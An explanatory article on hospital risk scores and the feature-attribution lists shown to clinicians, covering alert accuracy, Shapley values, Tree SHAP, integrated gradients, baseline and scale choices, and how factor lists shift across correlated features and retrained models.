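# Explaining hospital risk predictions to clinicians with lists of contributing factors

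## What are hospital risk scores, and what do their explanations show?

A hospital risk score is a model's estimate of the chance that a patient will have an event such as sepsis, a transfer to intensive care or death within a stated time. The model calculates the score from the patient's record. Developers build the model by finding which combinations of data tended to come before the event in the records of many earlier patients. Many hospitals show nurses and doctors the score with an explanation, usually a short list of the patient data that raised it. The central question is whether these lists help clinicians reject wrong predictions or only make them more willing to accept any prediction.

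Hospital risk scores are calculated from the electronic health record, which the US government page *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* describes as a digital version of the paper chart. The record holds the patient's age and sex, diagnoses, medications, test results, vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and staff notes.

Scores of this kind are common in American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 70% use AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients and 59% use it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. Among hospitals with predictive models, 74% get some or all of them from the company that supplies their record software. Epic Systems, the market leader, trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals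 and offers them to its other customers, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

### From the record to the alert

In this invented example, a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 2 a.m. a nurse counts 24 breaths a minute, up from 16 in the evening, and measures a pulse of 108 and a systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) of 98. The nurse turns up the oxygen and types all of this into the record.

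*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recalculates a patient's risk whenever a new entry is added to the record. The model uses 97 inputs, called features, which cover age, vital signs, laboratory results, the time of day, nurses' assessments, and trends. When a feature has no recent measurement, the model uses the last recorded value. The exception is lactate, a blood marker that often rises when tissues run short of oxygen. Doctors tend to order that test only for patients who are already getting worse, so the model drops the result after 24 hours and treats it as missing.

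The model turns the 97 values into a probability that the patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours, and the program rescales this to a score from 0 to 100. Her score is 94. The hospital has set the alert threshold at 93, so the software sends a message to the nurse and the doctor on call.

When Churpek and colleagues checked the model against past admissions at 21 hospitals, only 9.0% of scores at or above 93 came before a death or transfer in the next 24 hours. The woman's risk is therefore much closer to 10% than to 94%, though her score of 94 is easy to misread as a percentage.

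Next to the score, the nurse sees a factor list. A feature attribution method divides the prediction among the model's inputs, or features, by giving each one a number, and the list shows the features with the largest numbers. The list for her patient might be highest breathing rate in the past day, delivered oxygen, lowest systolic pressure, pulse, and age. The first four are also the most important features in eCARTv5 across all patients, but another patient's list could be quite different.

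All of this depends on someone entering the numbers. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) notes that record data often arrive late or with gaps, and that clinicians often notice subtle signs first. Calculating a score more often doesn't fix late or missing data. Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021) report in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* that Epic's Deterioration Index, a competing score, updates every 15 minutes. But if a nurse is too busy to chart until 4 a.m., it keeps using the evening's values.

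### What the scores predict, and who can act

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues and organs. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) gives the consensus criterion as an infection plus a rise of at least 2 points in a standard score of organ dysfunction.

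No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so the bedside nurse and doctor must quickly judge how to respond to a sepsis alert. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines (2026) recommend blood cultures, suggest measuring lactate, and tie the timing of antibiotics to how likely sepsis is. Patients with possible shock or probable sepsis should get antibiotics, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the guidelines allow a rapid investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, they suggest withholding antibiotics and monitoring the patient. Physicians may also make these decisions remotely. *UCHealth's virtual health center* describes physicians at a Colorado health system who follow sepsis predictions from off site and can order fluids and antibiotics in partnership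 with the bedside team.

Deterioration is a broader target, usually defined as death or transfer to intensive care, sometimes with resuscitation added. Models that predict it don't identify the cause. The alert goes to ward nurses and doctors or to a rapid response team, which comes to the bedside of patients who seem to be getting worse. Staff can then examine the patient, step up monitoring, or arrange a transfer. A false alarm takes up staff time and, as Patel and colleagues note, can lead to unnecessary tests and avoidable intensive care stays.

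Readmission scores estimate the chance of an unplanned return to hospital, commonly within 30 days of discharge. They are mostly useful to the people who plan discharges and follow-up. These people don't have to act within the hour, and they can book a clinic visit, arrange help at home or phone the patient after a few days.

Mortality scores estimate the risk of death over a longer period, often six months or a year. Epic's version is the End-of-Life Care Index. These scores would naturally go to the physician in charge or a palliative care team, who would then talk with the patient about what they want from treatment. A conversation about dying is harder to undo than an unneeded antibiotic, which a doctor can stop after two days.

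### How often the alerts are right

Three measures describe an alert's accuracy. The table shows them for Epic's first sepsis model at a threshold of 6, calculated from University of Michigan results in Patel and colleagues' review. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of the Michigan patients, or 66 in every 1,000.

| Measure | Definition | Per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the condition who set off an alert | 22 of 66 (33%) |
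| Specificity | Share of patients without the condition who set off no alert | 775 of 934 (83%) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that concern patients who have, or go on to have, the condition | 22 of 181 (12%) |

A specificity of 83% sounds respectable. But 17% of 934 people is 159 false alerts, against 22 true ones.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. In *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026) built a model at the Mayo Clinic that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The model had a sensitivity of 79%. Its specificity of 78% was lower than the sepsis model's, but 63% of its positive predictions were right because about a third of the patients were admitted. If only 6.6% had been admitted, the same sensitivity and specificity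 would have given a positive predictive value of about 20%.

Hospitals can also improve one measure by moving the threshold, but this worsens another. In eCARTv5, raising the threshold from 93 to 97 increases the positive predictive value from 9.0% to 14.2% but lowers sensitivity from 51.8% to 38.6%.

Researchers compare models without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the event higher than one who does not (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Patel and colleagues pooled the independent tests of Epic's models and got 0.79 for deterioration, 0.76 for end of life, 0.70 for readmission and 0.65 for sepsis. Epic itself reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the sepsis model. Newer versions, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients, may do better, but Patel and colleagues found only one published outside test of them. Based on the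 figures so far, most sepsis and deterioration alerts that a clinician opens are likely to be wrong.

### What the clinician sees

The simplest displays only mark which factors matter most. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a Johns Hopkins sepsis system whose page lists the measurements the model uses, with their values, and puts a star next to the most important ones. The page doesn't rank the measurements or give numbers for their importance.

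In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians explanations of one deterioration model. Some explanations listed the five features with the largest attributions, and sometimes one or two more. Each entry included a number and a time, so an item might be the oxygen delivered 25.8 hours after admission rather than oxygen in general.

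A bar chart shows the size of each such number by the length of a bar, which points one way if the feature raised the prediction and the other way if it lowered it. The Mayo Clinic charts use SHAP values, which measure how far each feature moved the patient's predicted probability from the model's average prediction. For the woman on the surgical ward, the chart might show that a normal temperature lowered her score. A doctor who doubts the alert would probably want to know this, but a list of only the features that raised the score would omit it.

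The other two forms, counterfactual explanations and if-then rules, do not use shares. A counterfactual explanation shows which input values would have to differ for the prediction to change. In one example from the 39-clinician study, a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less delivered oxygen and a higher systolic pressure would together have taken the patient out of the top 5% of risk. An if-then rule gives conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same. One rule for the same model was roughly that if lactate was above 1.4, delivered oxygen above 21% (ordinary air), breathing rate above 20 and heart rate above 92, each at a stated hour, the patient would stay in the top 5%, almost regardless of the other features.

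All of these displays describe the model's calculation, not the illness. If the woman's pulse is fast because she is bleeding internally, a drug to slow it would lower her score but could kill her.

### What an explanation is for

People want explanations for several reasons, which the literature often doesn't distinguish. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, adopt a general scheme of verification, improvement, learning and compliance with legal or moral standards, and add that people making a decision mostly want verification or learning. For a display on a hospital ward, it helps to divide the reasons slightly differently, into checking a prediction, choosing an action, learning how the model behaves, and persuading staff to use it.

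If the nurse had typed 42 breaths instead of 24 for the surgical patient, the factor list would have put the mistake at the top of the screen, and checking it would have taken seconds. The list can't show which treatment the patient needs, because fast breathing, a fast pulse and low blood pressure after bowel surgery fit an infection from a leaking join in the bowel, a hemorrhage or a clot in the lung. These need different treatments, but the list is the same for all of them. Over weeks of reading lists, a doctor may also notice that the score jumps whenever someone turns up the oxygen, even as a precaution, and discount the jump next time. That knowledge may be more useful than any single list, but a study that shows people one list at a time would miss it.

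Researchers measure, or simply assume, persuasion more often than any other purpose of explanations. The Mayo Clinic researchers gave clinician trust as a motive for their charts and acknowledged that they had not tested it. In Brown and colleagues' study of 39 clinicians, participants reported that all three kinds of explanation raised their trust in the model's predictions, and that attributions raised it most. But all five cases were high-risk predictions, and an expert had confirmed beforehand that the patients looked high-risk. Because the study included no plainly wrong prediction, we can't tell from the rise in trust whether the explanations would have helped clinicians reject one. The clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed used the Johns Hopkins alerts without fully understanding the model behind them, so using a system does not show that clinicians understand it.

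A list of contributing factors may persuade clinicians that an alert is correct without helping them check whether it is, because false alerts are usually based on real abnormal values. For example, a patient may be breathing fast because of pain, and a list with breathing rate at the top looks as sensible for that patient as it would for one with sepsis.

Hospitals should want appropriate reliance, where clinicians follow a prediction when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In the Michigan figures, only 22 of the 181 alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so a doctor who acted on every alert would treat 159 patients for a condition they did not have, while ignoring every alert would mean getting no help with the 22. A factor list improves matters only if it widens the gap between how often clinicians accept correct alerts and how often they accept false ones. To measure that gap,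 a study has to include both right and wrong predictions and count the responses to each separately. Brown and colleagues caution, based on earlier experiments, that explanations can make decisions worse when the prediction is wrong. The other 44 patients with sepsis never crossed the alert threshold, so a list that appears only with an alert cannot help them.

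## How is each factor's contribution calculated?

Many factor lists use a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee may add a lot if a certain colleague has already arrived and almost nothing otherwise, so Shapley's formula averages each employee's effect over every possible order of arrival.

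In a risk score, the features take the place of the employees and the predicted risk takes the place of the profit.

### A worked example

Suppose a sepsis model predicts a 4% risk for a patient when it has neither the lactate result nor the heart rate. It predicts 14% with lactate alone, 8% with heart rate alone, and 30% with both. Together, the two features raise the predicted risk by 26 percentage points, and calculating their contributions means dividing those points between them.

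If lactate comes first, it raises the risk by 10 points, from 4% to 14%, and heart rate then adds 16. If heart rate comes first, it adds 4 points and lactate then adds 22. Lactate's average over the two orders is (10 + 22) / 2 = 16 points, and heart rate's is (16 + 4) / 2 = 10 points. These averages sum to 26 points, the total increase in either order.

For any number of features, the formula is:

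$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, $F$ is the set of all features, and $|F|$ is the number of features. $S$ is any group of features without $i$, including the empty group, and the sum covers all such groups. $v(S)$ is the prediction when the model has only the features in $S$, so the square bracket gives the change in risk when $i$ joins that group. An exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which the features in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. With two features, it is always 1/2. With three, it is 1/3 if $i$ comes first, 1/3 if it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two groups $S$ possible when it comes second.

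Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, were not the first to apply this formula to prediction models, but their version, SHAP (for SHapley Additive exPlanations), became the popular one. They wanted contributions with three properties. The first is local accuracy, which means that the contributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

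In this equation, $f(x)$ is the prediction for patient $x$ and $\phi_0$ is the baseline, the prediction when the model has none of the patient's values. In the example, 30 = 4 + 16 + 10. The second property, consistency, requires that if developers change the model so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, the feature's contribution does not fall. The third, missingness, requires any absent feature to have a contribution of zero.

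Lundberg and Lee stated that among methods that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three properties. They relied on older results from game theory, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out that they did not prove the claim themselves. In practice, the contributions are unique only after someone has chosen a definition of $v(S)$, and several definitions are reasonable.

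### Replacing one value at a time

A simpler method is to replace one of the patient's values with the population average, keep the others unchanged, and record how far the prediction falls. Suppose the four figures above came from such replacements. Replacing lactate leaves only the heart rate and lowers the risk from 30% to 8%, a drop of 22 points. Replacing the heart rate instead leaves only lactate and lowers the risk to 14%, a drop of 16 points. The two drops sum to 38 points, although there are only 26 to explain.

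The extra 12 points come from the features' combined effect. Lactate adds 10 points by itself and heart rate adds 4, which leaves 12 that appear only when both are present. Replacing either feature removes all 12, so the replacement method counts them twice. Shapley values assign 6 to each feature.

| Method | Lactate | Heart rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Replacing each value separately | 22 | 16 | 38 |
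| Adding each value separately to the baseline | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| One order only, lactate first | 10 | 16 | 26 |

The overcounting can become absurdly large with more features. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) calculated replacement figures for QCancer, a tool for British general practitioners that estimates patients' cancer risk. Their fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, had a 31.9% predicted risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. They replaced her values one by one with those of a healthy 40-year-old woman. The resulting contributions were 30.8 points for difficulty swallowing, 28.7 for age, 22.1 for indigestion, 17.7 for smoking, 11.3 for appetite and −2.2 for body mass index. These add up to about 108 points, more than three times her predicted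 risk.

Each of those figures is still correct by itself. If the patient had no difficulty swallowing and everything else stayed the same, the model would predict about 1.1%. That is easier to interpret than a Shapley value, because lactate's 16 points in the first example is an average of two different effects and doesn't describe any single change to the record. A nurse who suspects a typing error in the record would probably find the replacement figure more useful. Shapley values are better for comparing features or showing how a whole prediction breaks down.

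### What it means for a feature to be absent

The formula needs a prediction for every group of features, but most models can't run with arbitrary values missing, so the software has to fill them in.

One option is to take the missing values from a single baseline patient, as Rago and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues warn that the choice of this patient can be arbitrary and that a truly neutral baseline may not exist.

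Another method is to use many earlier patients. For the 71-year-old woman on the surgical ward, the software might keep her breathing rate of 24, copy every other value from an earlier patient and run the model. It repeats this with a few hundred earlier patients and averages the predictions. This is interventional SHAP, which some researchers call marginal SHAP. However, some of the invented patients are impossible. If the model has one feature for the current breathing rate and another for the highest rate of the past day, the software may combine her maximum of 24 with someone else's current rate of 30.

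Conditional SHAP avoids this by drawing the missing values only from patients who resemble her on the values already in the group, such as patients who also breathe about 24 times a minute. The combinations are realistic, but they are hard to estimate because few or no earlier patients will match her on twenty features at once. Conditional SHAP can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and both are 1 in half of the cases. The average output is 0.5, so when both inputs are 1 and the output is 1, there is 0.5 to explain. Interventional SHAP gives all of it to the first input. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each, because anyone who knows the second input can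 work out the first.

Chen and colleagues describe the same effect in a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and systolic blood pressure, which strongly influenced the predictions.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values in the conditional way and used the interventional calculation as an approximation, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argued that the interventional calculation was right and should not be treated as an approximation to the conditional one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right method depends on the application, and that people must choose whether to describe the model or the relationships in the data. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as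 feature importance measures* (2020), some researchers count it as an advantage when a method picks up indirect influence. An auditor might want this when checking whether a model relies on race through other features.

The interventional version seems more suitable for a factor list on a ward. If body mass index appears on the list, a careful nurse may check the entry, which is wasted effort if the model never used that feature. However, correlated features cause difficulties for both versions.

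### Why tree models are fast to explain

A model with 97 features, such as eCARTv5, has 2⁹⁷ (about 1.6 × 10²⁹) possible groups of features, too many for any computer to run the model on all of them. General-purpose methods run it on a random sample of groups, so the contributions vary somewhat between calculations. Tree models allow a shortcut that doesn't need sampling.

A decision tree takes each patient through a series of splits, such as whether lactate is above 2, to an end point called a leaf, which holds a number. Large tree models add up the numbers from many small trees. Mahyoub, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, built one with 255 trees to detect sepsis at Virtua Health, a group of five hospitals in New Jersey. The model runs every hour in the hospitals' Epic record system, and the researchers used SHAP to interpret it.

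*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced the shortcut, Tree SHAP. It works because a patient passes only a handful of splits to reach any one leaf. Features that don't appear in those splits can't affect whether the patient gets there, so the algorithm needn't consider them separately for that leaf. It goes down each tree and tracks what share of the possible groups of features of each size leads to each leaf. Then it adds the results from all the trees, which is valid because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values.

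The direct calculation takes a number of steps per leaf proportional to $M \times 2^M$, where $M$ is the number of features. Tree SHAP reduces this to a number proportional to $D^2$, where $D$ is the largest number of splits in a row. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions for the 10,745 visits in their kidney disease data, which had 333 features. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) presented an algorithm that calculates exact values in linear time.

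Tree SHAP also has its own way of handling absent features. If lactate is absent and a tree splits on it, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training patients went each way. Suppose 20% of the training patients had high lactate and a predicted risk of 15%, while the other 80% had a risk of 3%. With lactate absent, the prediction is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4%. The arithmetic is exact for this way of handling absent features, but Chen and colleagues classify it as a biased estimate of conditional SHAP in their 2022 review.

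The interventional method also has a version for trees, which needs a set of background patients. The documentation of SHAP, the software library that grew out of this work, recommends between 100 and 1,000. By default, the library uses the interventional method if the programmer supplies background patients and follows both branches if not. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model on the same patient and get different factor lists if only one hospital's programmer supplied background patients.

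The library also offers a faster approximation that uses only one order, that of the splits the patient passes through. The ranking can then depend on how the tree orders its splits, as the last row of the table above shows. If the tree splits on lactate first, lactate gets 10 points and heart rate gets 16, so heart rate moves to the top of the list. A tree with the same predictions but the splits reversed would put lactate at the top. According to the documentation, this method gives too much weight to the lower splits.

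### Integrated gradients for neural networks

Neural networks have no leaves, so they need another method, especially when they use a patient's whole series of measurements, because each feature at each time is then a separate input. Brown and colleagues, who showed explanations to 39 clinicians, used a network with 55 features. If each feature had 24 hourly values, the network would have 1,320 inputs, and going through them in even one order would take more than a thousand runs of the model.

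They instead used integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). A gradient measures how fast the prediction changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient at the patient's own values can be misleading because a model's output may level off. For example, if the predicted risk rises with lactate up to 4 and then stays flat, a patient with a lactate of 8 has a gradient of zero for lactate, even though the high lactate raised the predicted risk a lot.

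Integrated gradients solves this by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline to the patient. The software starts with the baseline values and moves every input towards the patient's value at the same time, in small equal steps. At each step it calculates the gradient for each input. It then averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the distance that the input travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

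The patient's value for input $i$ is $x_i$ and the baseline value is $x'_i$. The number $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline values to 1 at the patient's values, and the integral is the average gradient between them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 runs of the network are enough to approximate the integral. As with Shapley values, the contributions sum to the patient's prediction minus the baseline prediction.

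In the first example, let $a$ and $b$ measure how far lactate and heart rate have moved from baseline (0) to the patient's value (1), and let the predicted risk be $4 + 10a + 4b + 12ab$. This gives the same 4%, 14%, 8% and 30% as before. When $a$ and $b$ rise together, the gradient for lactate grows from 10 to 22 and averages 16, while the gradient for heart rate grows from 4 to 16 and averages 10. These averages equal the Shapley values.

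Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are 0 and the actual values are 1 and 3. The first input is always the smaller on the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each input half. The researchers say it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

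For time series, the method calculates a separate contribution for every feature at every time. This helps a clinician see when something changed, but it also divides a feature's contribution across many times. A pulse that has been high for a whole day may have 24 small hourly contributions and never make the list, while one large change in oxygen ranks first.

Brown and colleagues took the median of 100 randomly chosen training patients as the baseline. They also converted the contributions into standard deviations from the average contribution. In one example, the contribution of a patient's oxygen was 4.5 standard deviations above the average of the others. This is useful for ranking the features, but a clinician can't tell from it whether the oxygen added two or twenty points of risk.

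### How the display changes the list

Even when the method is fixed, developers have several choices to make, and the baseline probably matters most. In a model that adds up its features, each one contributes its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the baseline average. Suppose a sepsis model adds 0.2 points of risk for each year of age. The average age in Virtua Health's training data was about 55, so the 71-year-old woman's age would add about 3.2 points. The average septic patient in the same data was almost 70, so with septic patients as the baseline, her age would add only about 0.2 points and would disappear from the list.

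The same feature can raise the predicted risk for some patients and lower it for others. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP to a model that predicts falls in 245,614 Scottish patients over 50, whose mean age was 67. Age contributed roughly nothing for patients near the mean, lowered the predicted risk for younger patients and raised it for older ones. A display built on this model could list being 60 as a protective factor, which makes sense only to a reader who knows that the comparison is with other people over 50.

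With an all-zero baseline, a factor's contribution can depend on how developers code it. Chen and colleagues describe a model in which developers can code men as 0 and women as 1, or the reverse, without changing any prediction. For the same man, his sex contributes 0 under the first coding and −10 under the second.

The meaning of a contribution also depends on its scale. Many models calculate log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and convert them to a probability at the end. For XGBoost, a common type of tree model, the SHAP library explains the log-odds unless the programmer asks for probabilities. Contributions in log-odds are hard to interpret because the same number can mean very different changes in risk. SAMueL's *Probability, odds, and SHAP values (log odds shifts)*, a guide to a model of stroke treatment, uses a starting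 probability of 25% as its example. A contribution of 1 raises that probability to about 48%, but it raises a starting probability of 4% only to about 10%.

The features often keep the same order on both scales. If the four risks in the lactate example are the model's direct outputs, lactate gets 62% of the total in percentage points and 63% in log-odds. But the order can change when one feature has a rare and very large effect. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses an artificial model that adds 1 to the log-odds if feature A is above 0 and 100 if feature B is above 1.5, which is rare. For a case with both features at 0, the log-odds contributions are −0.5 for A and −6.0 for B, so B comes first. In probabilities, A comes first, with −0.11 against −0.03 for B, because an extra 100 in log-odds can't push a probability past 100%. Lundberg and colleagues note that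 there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for such a change of scale, so the software has to calculate them again.

Developers can add contributions together to produce a shorter list of broader items, which clinicians may find easier to read. Seldon, a company that makes software for running models, does this in its explanation tool when several columns encode one variable, such as type of ward. The display that Barda and colleagues designed goes further by grouping related features, and it shows the individual features when the user hovers over a group. If six features about breathing contribute 2 points each, none of them may reach the top of an ungrouped list, but as a group they contribute 12 points and may come first. Grouping can also hide contributions that offset each other, as when a high pulse that adds 5 points and a falling trend that subtracts 4 become a single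 item worth 1 point.

Adding up the contributions of several features can give a different result from treating them as one feature from the start. Suppose a model adds 12 points only when three particular values are all abnormal. Each value gets 4 points, so two of them add up to 8. If the software instead treats those two as one feature, it splits the 12 points between two features, and the pair gets 6.

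Most displays show only the largest contributions, so the visible numbers no longer sum to the prediction minus the baseline. Suppose a patient's risk is 9 points above the baseline, and the five largest contributions are all positive and sum to 15. The other features must then subtract 6 points in total, perhaps through dozens of values that each lower the risk slightly. The doctor sees only the five features that raise the risk. Developers could easily add one more bar for all the remaining features combined, which would at least show that they lower the risk.

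*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order of features, and 0 no relation). The checklist is for research papers, but a ward display needs some of the same information. A heading such as "compared with the average patient on this ward, in percentage points" would give clinicians the baseline and the scale.

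### What the contributions leave open

A feature can make a large contribution without causing the illness. In *BOBM*, which describes a sepsis model from 2026, the lowest platelet count was one of the two most important features. Sepsis often lowers the platelet count, so a low count may be a result of the illness. *BOBM* describes SHAP values as statistical associations, which can reflect either direct causes or proxies for them.

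For the same reason, changing a feature may lower the score without lowering the patient's risk, as with the drug that slows a bleeding patient's pulse. The word "interventional" can be confusing here. Janzing and colleagues stress that the intervention changes the numbers entered into the computer and has nothing to do with causes in the outside world.

The contributions also don't show that the prediction is right. Despite its name, local accuracy only means that the contributions add up to whatever the model predicted. If the patient with the 30% risk score really had a risk of 5%, lactate would still get 16 points and heart rate 10.

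## How stable are factor lists on correlated and changing data?

Two models can give a patient the same score but different factor lists. This happens most easily when features carry overlapping information, as creatinine and urea do. The kidneys remove both from the blood, so the two levels usually rise together when the kidneys fail.

Suppose a hospital trains a deterioration model and retrains it a year later. Both versions are linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. The first version gives creatinine a weight of 0.6 and ignores urea, while the second gives each a weight of 0.3. A patient's creatinine and urea are both two standard deviations above average, and lactate adds 0.8 in both versions. Each feature's interventional SHAP value is again its weight times the patient's distance from the average.

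| | First model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Urea | 0 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Lactate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The two models' predictions agree, but the top factor changes from creatinine to lactate. A doctor who starts with the first item would think of the kidneys if it is creatinine and of sepsis or poor circulation if it is lactate. Each list describes its own model correctly. The models would disagree about a patient who is bleeding into the stomach, which can raise urea while creatinine stays normal, but such patients may be too rare to affect either model's measured accuracy.

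### Impossible patients and unused features

To calculate creatinine's contribution, interventional SHAP may combine a patient's high creatinine with the urea of someone with healthy kidneys. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that the model is then run on inputs unlike any it was trained on. This does little harm with a linear model, because its weights are the same for every input. A tree model or neural network can give almost any output for a combination that never occurred in training, so two models that make the same predictions for every real patient may make different ones for the invented inputs and produce different lists. Sarpong and Commey cite an argument that such inputs can lead to implausibly large contributions for highly correlated features.

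People who read explanations may not notice the problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that creates even more impossible cases because it draws every absent value independently, yet analysts rated it the clearest.

Conditional SHAP uses only realistic combinations. Suppose creatinine and urea have a correlation of 0.9 and lactate is unrelated to both. In the first model, learning creatinine alone raises the expected prediction by 1.2. Learning urea alone raises it by 1.08, because high urea makes high creatinine likely. Learning both still raises it by 1.2. Conditional SHAP averages each factor's contribution over the two orders of learning them, so creatinine gets (1.2 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.66 and urea gets (1.08 + 0) / 2 = 0.54. In the retrained model, each gets 0.6. Lactate now comes first in both lists, so the conditional version is more stable here.

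The drawback is that the first model's list assigns urea 0.54 although the model never uses it. The list also depends on which unused features the developers include. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the conditional explanation of a mortality model that did not use it, which lowered the relative importance of the other features.

### Measuring how much two lists differ

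Top-*k* overlap compares the *k* largest factors in each list. Researchers report it either as the percentage of the *k* factors that appear on both lists or as the Jaccard index, the number of shared factors divided by the number of distinct factors across both lists. Two lists of five that share three factors have an overlap of 60% and a Jaccard index of 3/7, or about 0.43.

Rank correlation compares the order of all the features. The usual version is Spearman's:

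$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two lists and $n$ is the number of features. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

A high rank correlation can hide large changes in the few factors shown on a ward display. Suppose a model has 97 features and retraining swaps the top five with the next five. The rank correlation is still 0.998, but the two five-item displays have nothing in common. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found a milder case in shipping data. Rank correlations between models were 0.83 to 0.98 because all the models gave most of the 47 features little importance, but the mean Jaccard index for the top five was only 0.44. Top-k overlap is closer to what clinicians would notice, since 30 of the 39 nurses and physicians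 in Brown and colleagues' study wanted to see only the few most important features.

### Disagreement on hospital data

Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, compared explanations for models built on records from two hospitals in Queensland, Australia. One task was to predict a deterioration alert in the next eight hours on adult wards. They used SHAP, the weights of a logistic regression, and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs. These are the top five features by each method when its results are added up over all patients.

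| Rank | SHAP | Regression weights | Deep Taylor Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic pressure | Number of systolic readings | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of vital signs recorded | Number of breathing-rate readings | Number of vital signs recorded |
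| 5 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Diastolic pressure | Oxygen saturation |

Only oxygen saturation is on all three lists. For readmission to a children's hospital, the methods agreed on the top feature, the number of previous inpatient stays, but SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition had none of their other four features in common. Each method explained a different kind of model, so the differences could come from the methods, the models or both.

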